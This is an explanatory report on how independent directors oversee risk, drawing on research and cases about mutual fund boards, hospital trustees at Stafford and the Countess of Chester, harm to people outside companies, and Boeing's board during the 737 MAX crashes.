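One explanation is that directors knew which funds were bad and avoided them. Cremers and colleagues used a simple model to separate this from the idea that ownership makes directors work harder:

1. Suppose each director invests in half of the funds. If they choose using inside knowledge, the funds each director owns should beat the ones that director avoids.
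2. Suppose instead that directors choose at random, and a fund does better as long as at least one director owns it. A fund that one director avoids will then usually have a colleague's money in it, and will do well anyway.
3. With eight directors, the chance that none of the other seven owns the fund is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The funds a director owns should therefore do hardly any better than the ones that director avoids.

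The data fitted the second idea. Among 113 directors who owned some of their funds but not others, the funds they owned did slightly worse than the funds they did not own. The underperformance was also concentrated in large funds and in funds that traded heavily, where Cremers and colleagues expected monitoring to matter most.

Even with inside knowledge ruled out, ownership may not have caused the better returns. A well-run family may both encourage its directors to invest and hire good fund managers. The sample also included only 19 families. Cremers and colleagues say their results imply association, not necessarily causation.

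Directors' investments also seem too small to give them much financial incentive to challenge the fund family. In Chen and colleagues' sample, independent directors earned an average of about $80,000 a year from the fund family. A director with the average $267,000 invested would gain $267 a year from a fee cut of 0.10 percentage points. Even a 2% improvement in returns on every fund would be worth only about $5,300 a year, which is little reason to risk losing a seat that pays $80,000. Directors who invest may already be more conscientious, or may pay more attention to a fund once their own savings are in it, but requiring reluctant directors to buy shares might produce neither benefit.

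### The fight over the 75% rule

The SEC responded to the scandals by trying to make fund boards more independent. A rule it had adopted in 2001 already required an independent majority at funds that use certain common exemptions from the 1940 Act, which nearly all funds do. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2004) raised the minimum to 75% and required an independent chair. The chair requirement was a much bigger change, because only 19% of funds in Ferris and Yan's sample had an independent chair in 2002.

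The SEC argued that advisers could dominate boards through their "monopoly over information about the fund" and their influence over the agenda. It said an independent chair would decide what the board discussed and could more easily refuse the adviser's requests. Opponents replied that a chair who was an executive of the adviser would know more, and that independent directors should be free to choose whoever they thought best. They also wanted proof that independent chairs improved returns or lowered costs. The SEC called the existing evidence "limited and conflicting" and relied partly on its own experience. It also conceded that the new rules might not have prevented all the abuses.

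*Corporate Governance of Mutual Funds* (2007), a law review article, recounts that two of the five SEC commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, dissented, and that the US Chamber of Commerce sued. In June 2005 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had the power to make the rule but had not properly considered its costs or an alternative based on disclosure. The SEC adopted the rule again eight days later. In April 2006 the court struck down both requirements because the SEC had estimated the costs using material the public had not had a chance to comment on.

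The SEC asked for comments again that December and published two studies. One reviewed the research, and the other examined the strength of its statistical tests, according to the Investment Company Institute (2007), the fund industry's trade association. The strength of the tests deserved more attention than it got. Suppose independent chairs raise returns by 0.2% a year, and researchers compare 62 fund families that have one with 62 that don't. If families' returns typically differ by 3% for other reasons, the margin of error is about 1.1%, and the researchers will almost certainly fail to detect the effect. Yet across the industry in 2002, a 0.2% increase would have been worth about $11 billion a year.

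So the failure to find a benefit was weak evidence against independent chairs, but the SEC also lacked good evidence that they helped. The SEC never reinstated the two requirements. Atkins, who had voted against them, became its chairman in 2025.

### What courts and regulators leave to directors

Investors can sue an adviser over excessive fees, but judges mostly defer to boards. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), investors in the Oakmark funds complained that the adviser charged them more than it charged its institutional clients. The US Supreme Court held that an adviser breaks the law only if its fee is so large that it bears no reasonable relation to the services and could not have come from bargaining between independent parties. If well-informed directors followed a careful process, a judge should give their decision considerable weight, even if the judge would have chosen a lower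 fee. If the adviser hid important information or the process was poor, the judge should examine the board's decision more closely.

This caps fees well above what a tough negotiator might get. Investors later took AXA, Hartford and BlackRock to trial over fund fees and lost each time. As with the Caremark duty, the law gives directors a strong reason to document a careful review but can't make them bargain hard.

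Regulators still give boards new conflicts to manage. In November 2025 the SEC allowed Dimensional Fund Advisors to offer ordinary and exchange-traded shares in the same fund. When holders of the ordinary shares withdraw cash, the fund may have to sell investments, and holders of the exchange-traded shares then bear part of the cost. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must find that the arrangement serves the interests of both groups.

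### From yearly fees to rare accidents

Independent directors may be able to lower a fund's fee a little even though they can't credibly threaten to replace the adviser. The directors of the chemicals company have one advantage over them, because they can dismiss the chief executive. But they lack most of what helps fund directors, who have a published fee to examine, similar funds to compare it with and a fixed date each year on which they must decide.

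A director can see at once that a fee of 0.60% is higher than a rival's 0.50%. Accident risk is harder to compare. Suppose one plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 2% chance. Over ten years, the safer plant has a 90% chance of a clean record and the other has an 82% chance. The directors will usually see two clean records, even though one plant is twice as dangerous as the other.

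The trading scandals are a closer parallel to the sticking valve. The adviser's own staff knew about the abuses and had reasons not to report them, and boards with large independent majorities failed to prevent them. If the lower odds at fund families with pricing committees reflect a real effect, making particular directors responsible for a known weak point may help more than adding another independent director, but only for dangers that someone has thought to assign.

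## Nonprofit and hospital boards overseeing quality and safety

Trustees of nonprofit hospitals have no ownership stake in them, yet in a large American survey, fewer than half of these hospitals' boards ranked quality of care among their top two priorities. Hospitals whose boards paid more attention to quality tended to give better care, though it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the boards. At two English hospitals that failed badly, directors heard serious warnings but accepted explanations that let them delay acting.

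### What changes when nobody owns the organisation

A nonprofit has no shareholders. American tax law lets it earn a surplus but not distribute it to the people who control the organization. Its directors, often called trustees, may take reasonable pay, but most are unpaid. Very few have a financial interest in its decisions, although a builder on a hospital's board may hope to win construction work from it, and a doctor may depend on it for patients.

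Trustees also answer to fewer people than company directors do. In many nonprofits they choose their own successors, and if they neglect their duties, the state's attorney general is the main party who can sue them. Nonprofits also have no share price, the signal that Gordon thought had let outsiders replace insiders on company boards.

Nonprofits run about half of American hospitals. Their boards provide the closest large body of evidence on directors who oversee risks of death and injury without a financial stake, and they are also relevant to OpenAI because its parent is a nonprofit. However, the main American survey compares nonprofit hospitals only with one another, so it can suggest whether attentive trustees get better results than inattentive ones, but not what would happen if trustees owned shares.

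### How much attention trustees pay

Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed board chairs of nonprofit acute-care hospitals. They approached 1,000 chairs, and 722 replied between November 2007 and January 2008, according to *When quality matters to boards hospitals do better* (2009), a summary by AHCJ, an association of health journalists. The chairs ranked quality against financial performance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and benefit to the community, HealthLeaders reported.

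Fewer than half of hospital boards ranked quality of care among their top two priorities, and only 44% counted it among their two main criteria for judging the chief executive, according to O'Reilly (2009), in *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list*. Fewer than two-thirds of boards discussed quality at every meeting, and most spent less than 20% of their time on it. Few chairs reported any training in quality.

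So removing the profit motive did not by itself make directors focus on safety. A hospital without owners still has to pay its staff and lenders, and its financial problems show up in monthly figures. James Reinertsen, a former hospital chief executive whom O'Reilly interviewed, thought boards assumed that care was already good and looked for leaders who could handle finance and growth. If he is right, most of these trustees didn't think there was a safety problem, so they weren't weighing patients' safety against money.

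A later survey in England supports him. Jha and colleagues heard from 132 of 171 hospital chairs, who knew more about quality than the American chairs and spent a larger share of their time on it. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their own hospitals were.

### Which board practices go with better care

Boards at high-performing American hospitals were about twice as likely as boards at low-performing ones to stress quality when judging the chief executive, according to Jha's figures, reported in The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives*. Jha and Epstein measured performance with published Hospital Quality Alliance scores, which record how often a hospital gives patients the recommended treatment.

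A 2009 study by Jiang and colleagues looked at deaths in 490 American hospitals. Its information about the boards came from hospital chief executives and presidents. The table gives some of its results, as reported in a 2014 systematic review, *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. The score combines several death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and lower is better.

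| Board practice | Death score with the practice | Death score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is a specific item at board meetings | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| The board has a quality committee | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| The board sets strategic goals for quality | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Senior executives' evaluations depend on quality and safety | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| The board hears what was done after patients came to harm | 7.0 | 6.6 |

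All the differences are statistically significant except the last. Hospitals with a quality committee had a death score about a fifth lower, which would be a very large benefit if the committee had caused it. But they gave the recommended treatment only slightly more often (83.8% of the time versus 80.2%), which seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in deaths. Either the committees improved things that the treatment measures missed, or these hospitals were better for other reasons, such as having more nurses.

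The last row is the most relevant to the sticking valve problem because it concerns whether news of particular dangers reaches the board. The practice made no visible difference, which is disappointing, but the question was crude. A chief executive could truthfully answer yes whether the directors got a frank account of each death or only a green dot. Hospitals that harm more patients may also have more to report.

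### Do good hospitals simply attract attentive boards?

A well-run hospital may have both good care and an attentive board without either causing the other. Capable people like to join successful institutions, and a chief executive who cares about safety will put it on the board's agenda. Chairs of hospitals with good published scores may also be more willing to tell a researcher that quality is their top priority. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because the board of a hospital in trouble with regulators has to discuss quality constantly.

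If boards improve care, they presumably do it through managers, so hospitals with better boards should also have better management. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied this link in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*. According to Healthcare Finance News, they looked at 103 acute-care hospitals in the United States and England and scored management from 1 to 5.

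Relias Media reports that hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score 0.297 standard deviations higher. Better-managed hospitals gave better care. Hospitals whose boards used clinical quality data well tended to have managers who were good at setting targets and running operations.

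We would expect this if boards worked through managers, but also if a good chief executive improved both. Even if every link were causal, the effect would be modest. If better management is tied to better care as strongly as better boards are to better management, improving a board by one standard deviation would raise the quality of care by about 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3). That would move a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

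Other differences between the hospitals matter too. A third of those with above-median management were teaching hospitals, compared with 14% of the others. Teaching hospitals may attract both better doctors and more knowledgeable trustees.

The English survey weakens the case that board attention alone improves care. Chairs in England paid more attention to quality than those in the United States, but the link between a board's attention and its hospital's performance was generally weaker. One possible reason is that national rules push English boards towards similar habits, which leaves less variation to study. Another is that much of the American link came from other characteristics of hospitals with attentive boards.

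Surveys may also be too crude to measure how boards affect quality. Brown (2019), in *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, notes that most studies ask about only a few board practices. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017), in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, noted that little was known about what boards do to improve care. A better test would use a rule that forced some hospitals to set up a quality committee. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues ran that kind of test on bank risk committees, they found no measurable benefit. The same could well be true of hospital quality committees, so the table above probably overstates what a hospital would gain by adding one.

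### Doctors on the board

A 2024 review, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, covers studies of doctors who run hospitals or sit on their boards. Most of the studies found better care where doctors had a larger role. For instance, Gianluca Veronesi and colleagues linked clinicians on English hospital boards to better quality ratings and more satisfied patients. One study in the review found no difference in death rates, and another found better care but worse finances.

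These too are correlations, and a hospital that respects its doctors may both give them board seats and listen to them on the wards. If the effect is real, it doesn't favour independence in particular, because many doctors on hospital boards work at the hospital. In England, the medical director has a board seat as an executive. Like the head of operations at the chemicals company, these doctors know what is happening but report to the chief executive. An independent director who trained as a doctor elsewhere would have some of the same knowledge without reporting to the chief executive.

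### What the board at Stafford heard

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, neglected its patients for several years up to 2009. Some lay in soiled sheets or could not reach food and water, and receptionists with no medical training decided which emergency patients needed help first. The hospital was part of the National Health Service (NHS), where public bodies called trusts run the hospitals. Stafford's trust, Mid Staffordshire, had no shareholders, and its board combined executives with part-time outside directors, known in Britain as non-executive directors.

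There were many warnings. Patients and their families complained, and surveys of patients and staff gave poor results. In January 2007 the Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department dysfunctional. In April 2007 a published guide gave the hospital a mortality ratio of 127, meaning 127 deaths for every 100 expected from its patients' ages and illnesses.

The trust put much of its effort into checking whether errors in its records explained the ratio, which was reasonable. Suppose 1,270 patients die at a hospital where the statistical model predicts 1,000 deaths, giving a ratio of 127. If clerks failed to record that many patients also had heart disease or diabetes, and complete records would raise the predicted number to 1,270, then correcting the records would lower the ratio to 100 without any change in care.

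A hospital can have both poor records and poor care. The board could investigate the records from the office, but to investigate the care, directors had to walk the wards and read the complaints, which they mostly saw as totals. They already had the most important figure, and they failed less because they lacked information than because they chose the more comfortable explanation for it, poor records.

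The board focused mostly on money. The trust set out to save £10 million in 2006–07, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. It wanted to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more freedom from central control and required sound finances. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of care, read three years of board minutes and found that finance, targets and foundation status dominated the meetings. Monitor, a separate regulator, granted the new status in February 2008, a month before the Healthcare Commission opened its investigation.

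The confusion went beyond Stafford. *Hospital governance accountability structure*, a 2024 review, describes interviews at six foundation trusts. Directors there felt strongly accountable to the regulator, Monitor, above all for finances, but were less sure who was accountable for the quality of care. Directors who own no shares still respond to whoever can reward or embarrass them, and at these trusts that was a regulator focused on finances.

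In his 2013 report, Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, blamed the patients' suffering primarily on a serious failure by the trust's board. He found that the board had not listened enough to patients and staff, had tolerated poor standards, and had put meeting targets, balancing the books and winning foundation status ahead of decent care. He also criticised the regulators and the health service's local managers, who had seen many of the same warning signs but had each assumed that someone else was acting on them.

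Boards have since tried to see conditions on the wards more directly. In a 2024 survey by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, most respondents said that their directors checked what they heard about safety by visiting wards and departments. Some of these visits are unannounced, so staff cannot prepare the ward beforehand.

### Doctors' warnings at the Countess of Chester

Boards can't act on risks that others keep from them, as the Chartered Governance Institute's *Ockenden review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS* argued after a 2026 review of maternity care in Nottingham. But at the Countess of Chester Hospital, doctors took their suspicions to the board in person, and it still did not call the police.

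A court convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse there, of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016. The commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice is considering whether she should be able to appeal. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, published on 15 September 2026, examines how the hospital and others responded to the deaths. The inquiry did not reconsider the convictions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026).

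On 14 July 2016 senior doctors attended an extraordinary board meeting, where one of them called their suspicions about Letby the "elephant in the room". The board accepted the executives' plan, which did not involve the police. Ham (2026), a health policy specialist who has sat on several NHS boards, writes in the commentary *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that one non-executive objected. He took his concerns to the nursing director because he thought Letby would be a danger to patients even under supervision. His colleagues sided with the chair. The hospital moved Letby from the neonatal unit to clerical work that month.

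From then on the directors relied on what executives told them. In September 2016 the medical director, Ian Harvey, told the board's quality committee that an outside review by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health had raised no immediate concerns. But the college had called for an investigation of Letby, according to the BBC's *Letby hospital boss accepts 'big personal failure'*. In January 2017, at a board meeting the doctors were not invited to, Harvey recommended helping her return to the unit. The hospital did not contact the police until May.

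This board had a quality committee, a practice associated with far fewer deaths in the American figures, but the committee didn't protect it from an inaccurate briefing. The chair, Duncan Nichol, had once run the NHS's national management, but his experience didn't help much either. He told the inquiry that leaving the doctors out of the January meeting was a "big failure" on his part. Chapter 37 of the Thirlwall Inquiry's report notes that the other non-executives included accountants and people from business, and that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasized finance.

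The inquiry found that some babies would have lived if people had acted earlier. This finding can't apply to the board's delay after July 2016, because the deaths that led to the convictions had already happened. Ham thinks the delay may still have mattered for other families, and he finds it strange that the inquiry heavily blamed the executives but did not criticise the board. Francis had held the board primarily responsible. Ham is more forgiving of the individual directors, since a non-executive typically has three or four days a month for the job and few have clinical training.

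Under the rules for protecting patients, the inquiry said, "Suspicion is enough." The board therefore didn't have to decide whether a nurse had murdered anyone, which such directors are badly placed to do. It eventually consulted a criminal barrister, Simon Medland, who found no evidence of a crime but, as Nichol remembered it, advised calling the police if the deaths were still unexplained. Nichol said he wished the board had had that advice in July 2016.

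## Harm to people outside the company and why board studies rarely measure it

Studies of company boards mostly measure losses to shareholders and lenders, unlike hospital studies, which can count deaths. Those losses show up in share prices and accounts, while harm to other people is harder to measure and the worst of it is too rare to study. The few studies of harm to workers, customers or the environment have conflicting findings on whether independent directors reduce it. At Boeing, most directors came from outside the company, but no board committee was responsible for the safety of its planes until after two crashes had killed 346 people.

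### Who bears the risks that researchers measure

Research on boards and risk mostly uses four kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it captures | Who mainly bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Return volatility | How much the share return varies | Shareholders |
| Share-price crashes | Sudden, extreme falls in the share price | Shareholders |
| Leverage | How much the company has borrowed | Lenders, and shareholders, whose gains and losses it magnifies |
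| Distance from default, such as the Z-score | How far profits or assets could fall before the company could not pay its debts | Lenders, and at banks also depositors and the state |

Harm to workers, customers or neighbours affects these measures only if it costs the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP ran up roughly $54 billion in legal and cleanup costs (Malm and Mobbs 2016, *Independent Directors and Corporate Litigation*). BP was large enough to pay, but a smaller company would have gone bankrupt, leaving its victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining costs.

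Suppose the chemicals company, which is worth $3 billion, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $54 billion of damage. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only their $3 billion.

| | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss per year | Saved per year by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $3 billion | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Everyone else | $51 billion | $51 million | $25.5 million |
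| Total | $54 billion | $54 million | $27 million |

Halving the risk for $10 million a year would be a bargain for society. But shareholders would pay $10 million to save $1.5 million, so a well-informed director who cared only about them would refuse, just as she would approve the mortgage gamble at the bank. If the accident did $540 billion of damage instead, the shareholders' row would not change.

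Volatility barely reflects the danger either. If the company's shares would otherwise have an annual volatility of 30%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything raises the true figure to about 30.2%. In a year without an accident, which is nearly every year, a researcher would still measure 30%.

A company's finances are some guide to harm to its workers. *The Effects of Firm Financing on Workplace Safety*, which uses injury records from individual workplaces, finds that injury rates rise with a company's debt. They also rise when a company unexpectedly runs short of cash, especially if it has borrowed a lot. This is probably because companies cut safety spending when they lack money. A board that keeps debt low may therefore protect workers as well as lenders, but a company with little debt and excellent profits can still be dangerous.

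### When a higher share price is bad for shareholders

The usual defence of running companies for their share price is that what benefits shareholders roughly benefits society. In a 2012 lecture, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, the law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon (who also wrote the history of independent directors) set out three conditions for this to be true:

- the share price is the best available guide to the company's future cash flows;
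- investors can diversify, so that the risks one company takes matter little to them;
- law and regulation make the company pay for the harm it does to others.

Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, argue that the second and third conditions fail for large banks. A bank's collapse can bring down other banks and cut off credit to ordinary businesses, but courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses of this kind. Even if they did, the bank would owe the money only when it was already bankrupt, so the threat of damages would do little to deter it. Governments also tend to rescue large banks before they collapse.

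Regulation is the usual remedy when lawsuits don't work. But Armour and Gordon expect the pursuit of shareholder value to keep undermining regulation, because the cheapest way to raise a bank's share price may be to lobby for weaker rules or find gaps in existing ones.

Their most original point is that the bank's own shareholders lose too. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of a large bank and 1% of every other listed company, which together are worth $50 trillion. The bank's directors approve a strategy that raises the bank's value by $1 billion but adds a 1% chance of a crisis that would cut the other companies' value by 2%. The fund gains $10 million on its bank shares and loses an expected $100 million on the rest. The bank's share price has risen, so its directors have done well by the usual standard.

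Courts normally avoid second-guessing directors' business decisions, partly because diversified shareholders want companies to take risks. That reason doesn't apply to large banks if those shareholders want them to take fewer risks. Armour and Gordon therefore propose that directors and executives of large banks owe the bank damages if their misconduct contributed to large losses, even if the bank survives. They say they are much more confident about the problem than about this solution.

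They also overstate the evidence on boards. They cite Pathan, Erkens and others for the claim that the banks that took the greatest risks and lost the most were those with the strongest incentives to raise the share price, and they count oversight by independent directors among those incentives. But neither Pathan nor Erkens and colleagues found that independent directors had led companies to take more risk. The argument about diversified shareholders doesn't depend on those studies, though.

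Diversified shareholders have a financial reason to prevent harm only when it spreads through the economy. If an explosion destroyed the town around the chemical plant, a fund that owned a little of everything would lose very little. Enriques and Romano similarly think that most companies should maximise their own value, but that the law should use diversified shareholders' preferences to restrain "central" companies, which could contribute to catastrophes such as climate change or a financial crisis. Directors who are paid in one company's shares have a conflicting incentive, because they gain when that company's price rises, whatever happens to the rest of the market.

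### Pollution, injuries and lawsuits

*Corporate boards and outside stakeholders as determinants of environmental litigation* (Kassinis and Vafeas, 2002), one of the earlier studies of external harm, examined why some American companies break environmental laws and others don't. Companies with large boards were more likely to break them, as were companies with more directors from peer firms. The second result is surprising because directors from similar businesses ought to know what to ask about, though they may also share the industry's view of what is normal. Both results are correlations, and large companies tend to have bigger boards and more sites where something can go wrong.

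Later evidence on board size points the other way. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) studied American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 and found lower emissions at public companies with larger boards. They also found that public companies were more likely to pollute and incur environmental penalties than independent private ones.

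The most detailed evidence for a benefit from independence is about workplace injuries. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared workplace records from 1996 to 2008 at companies that the 2003 stock exchange rules required to adopt an independent board and at companies that already had one (*How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). The sample had 377 parent companies, 88 of which had to change their boards, and almost 35,000 yearly workplace records (*Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, Safety+Health).

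At the companies that had to change, the rate of injuries and illnesses fell by 9% of its average relative to the comparison group. At a factory with 50 injuries a year, a 9% reduction would mean four or five fewer. The probability of violating federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. The companies also spent more on safety relative to their sales and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety.

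However, safety improved mainly at companies where long-term, employee-friendly institutions owned more of the shares than usual. It also improved more where workers were more likely to sue and the press paid more attention. Guo and Wang conclude that independent directors corrected managers who had been spending less on safety than shareholders wanted. If so, workers benefited because their interests matched those of the largest shareholders. People living near a plant would get the same protection only if shareholders cared about them too, or expected to lose money if the company harmed them.

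A 2022 conference paper, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, also used the post-Enron reforms but found that injuries *rose* at companies that moved to independent boards. These companies also became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Outside directors who focus on short-term profits could have this effect. Guo and Wang's account is more detailed, but two studies of nearly the same change should agree on whether injuries rose or fell. Atanasov and Black's criticisms of research using these rules may help explain the disagreement, since the companies that had to change their boards may already have been following different trends from the others.

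Lawsuits cover more kinds of harm. Malm and Mobbs collected 33,268 suits filed against S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2011 and sorted them into fourteen types. Most studies of directors and lawsuits are about securities suits, which made up only 4.7% of the 2010 filings in their data.

After the rules changed, companies that had to add independent directors faced fewer lawsuits over the environment, dangerous products, pensions, employment and other matters than the comparison group did. The result held when Malm and Mobbs matched companies by size and when they compared each company with itself over time. But the number of suits is a crude measure of harm, because a suit over a broken toaster counts the same as one over an oil spill.

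Malm and Mobbs then looked at companies that probably needed inside knowledge on their boards, such as those with high capital spending and long-serving chief executives. Adding independent directors had a worse effect on employment and product liability suits at these companies than at others that also had to change their boards. Malm and Mobbs describe this as an increase in suits, but the estimate they emphasise is relative to those other companies, so it shows a smaller benefit and not necessarily any harm. Either result fits the idea that independent directors struggle with dangers that are visible only from inside the company.

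At General Motors, for example, at least 80% of the directors had been independent since 2002. In 2014, when the company was recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, the directors wanted to know why data about the Chevrolet Cobalt had not reached them. The company then added a union representative to the board, which may have given directors another source of information about the factories.

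Some of the apparent effect of independence may come from who the new directors were. Malm and Mobbs found that companies that had to change their boards added women faster than other companies. *The Eco Gender Gap in Boardrooms* (Hsu, Li and Pan, 2024) found that no other characteristic of boards or directors consistently explained environmental performance better than the share of women. Research on 266 companies from 2002 to 2011, described by the Mendoza School of Business, also links women on the board to safer workplaces. These findings could all reflect companies that already cared more about such issues, but they make it harder to credit independence itself.

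Making managers serve shareholders better can also increase external harm. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, studied American coal companies. When ownership is spread among many shareholders, they find it harder to watch managers, so companies rely more on performance pay. Dispersed ownership raised production by 11% and safety violations by 33%, or about 20% more violations per ton of coal. Chen and Wittry write in *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that solving one agency problem may create another between the company and society. The study is about ownership and pay, but independent directors set executives' pay, and many believe in tying it to performance.

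Evidence from broader social responsibility scores is mixed. Chintrakarn and colleagues found cuts in the United States, but *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World* finds that governance reforms in many countries raised companies' environmental and social scores, particularly where institutions owned more of the shares. National reforms usually change several things at once, so the rise can't be attributed to independence alone. *Renewable Governance*, which covers 3,293 companies in 41 countries, links two ways of renewing boards to better environmental performance and suggests that the link is stronger where institutional investors are more motivated. The importance of investors is the most consistent finding in this research, and it suggests that independent directors tend to do what shareholders want, whether that helps or harms people outside the company.

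### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an older plane, partly so that airlines could avoid costly pilot training. Its larger engines tended to tip the nose up in flight. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor showed it was too high. Sensors of that type had often failed, and a false reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

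Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware. The following account comes from Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's 2021 ruling in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The court took the facts alleged in the complaint as true because the case was at an early stage.

From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, pay, special programmes, and governance and nominations. None of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general, but it concentrated on production and finance, such as whether suppliers could keep up. It never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX from the plane's development to its grounding. A director who retired in 2011 said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

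The board did hear about a programme to reduce injuries among Boeing's own workers. In March 2019, after both crashes, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, added safety figures to his monthly report, covering lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. Directors could not have learned anything about the sensor from these figures.

When Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, no director asked what the larger engines would mean for safety, according to three people who were there. Directors asked about engine options, schedules and customers' contracts. They then left the final design to James McNerney, the chief executive at the time.

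In 2013 some Boeing engineers proposed a feature that would have detected false readings from the sensor, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory wrote about being hesitant to put family members on a Boeing plane. Middle managers handled concerns like these through an internal safety review board, which had no way to report to the directors.

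The first crash was a warning that no one could keep from the directors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two or three years unless Boeing fixed the software. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later and told them that the company believed the planes were safe. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about the software, he said the article was false.

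The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in an optional call without minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, Muilenburg told them that Boeing's shares had recently closed at a record high. Later that month, on the 25th, they decided to put off any investigation of their own at least until regulators had finished theirs, and the second crash came thirteen days later.

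The directors could hardly have acted on the sensor in 2015, because they had never heard about it. By November 2018 they knew enough to ask for an independent account, but they accepted the chief executive's version instead. The board at Stafford Hospital had responded in much the same way to its death figures.

Zurn ruled in September 2021 that the shareholders could pursue most of their claim against the directors. The shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors broke the Caremark duty in both possible ways, by having no system for reporting on the safety of planes and by ignoring the warning from the first crash. She dismissed a claim over Muilenburg's departure. She also dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue the executives. The directors then agreed to settle for $237.5 million,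 according to JD Supra, so no court decided whether they had broken their duty.

The settlement was about 1% of the $22.5 billion or more that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it by 2020. As in any derivative suit, the money went to the company, not to the victims' families. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous for corporate law to recognise the company and its shareholders as "another set of victims". The Caremark duty protects passengers only to the extent that harming them also harms the company. The families could seek compensation in other ways, including from a $500 million fund in Boeing's agreement with federal prosecutors.

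The board had begun to change before the ruling. In April 2019 it formed a temporary committee on how Boeing designed and built its planes. Edmund Giambastiani was the only director at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and a month later it set up an organisation to investigate employees' safety concerns, through which those concerns could reach the directors for the first time. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes after the first crash. The board removed him in December but let him keep unvested share awards worth about $38.6 million.

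One lesson lawyers drew for other companies was to keep better records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to monitor "mission critical" safety and document that they do. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the ruling in a series of cases that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product safety failures.

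Boeing still had safety problems after it created the new committee. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Nobody died. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but one company's record can't show whether it did.

### How many company-years it would take

Suppose better boards cut the yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 companies to 1 in 2,000. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The standard formula for the number of company-years they need in each group is:

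n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0005. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each group needs about 47,000 company-years, in which we would expect about 47 disasters with ordinary boards and 24 with better ones. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as the harm gets rarer. The last column assumes researchers can split 1,500 companies into two equal groups.

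| Yearly risk that better boards cut in half | Company-years needed in each group | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 200 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 630 |

Real studies would need even more data, because companies choose their boards and a disaster at one company can change the risk at others. Technology and regulation would also change greatly over 63 years. In Guo and Wang's study, the 88 companies that had to change their boards provide at most about 1,100 company-years. At an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, we would expect about one disaster in that sample, so even a study that measures injuries well provides no direct evidence about disasters.

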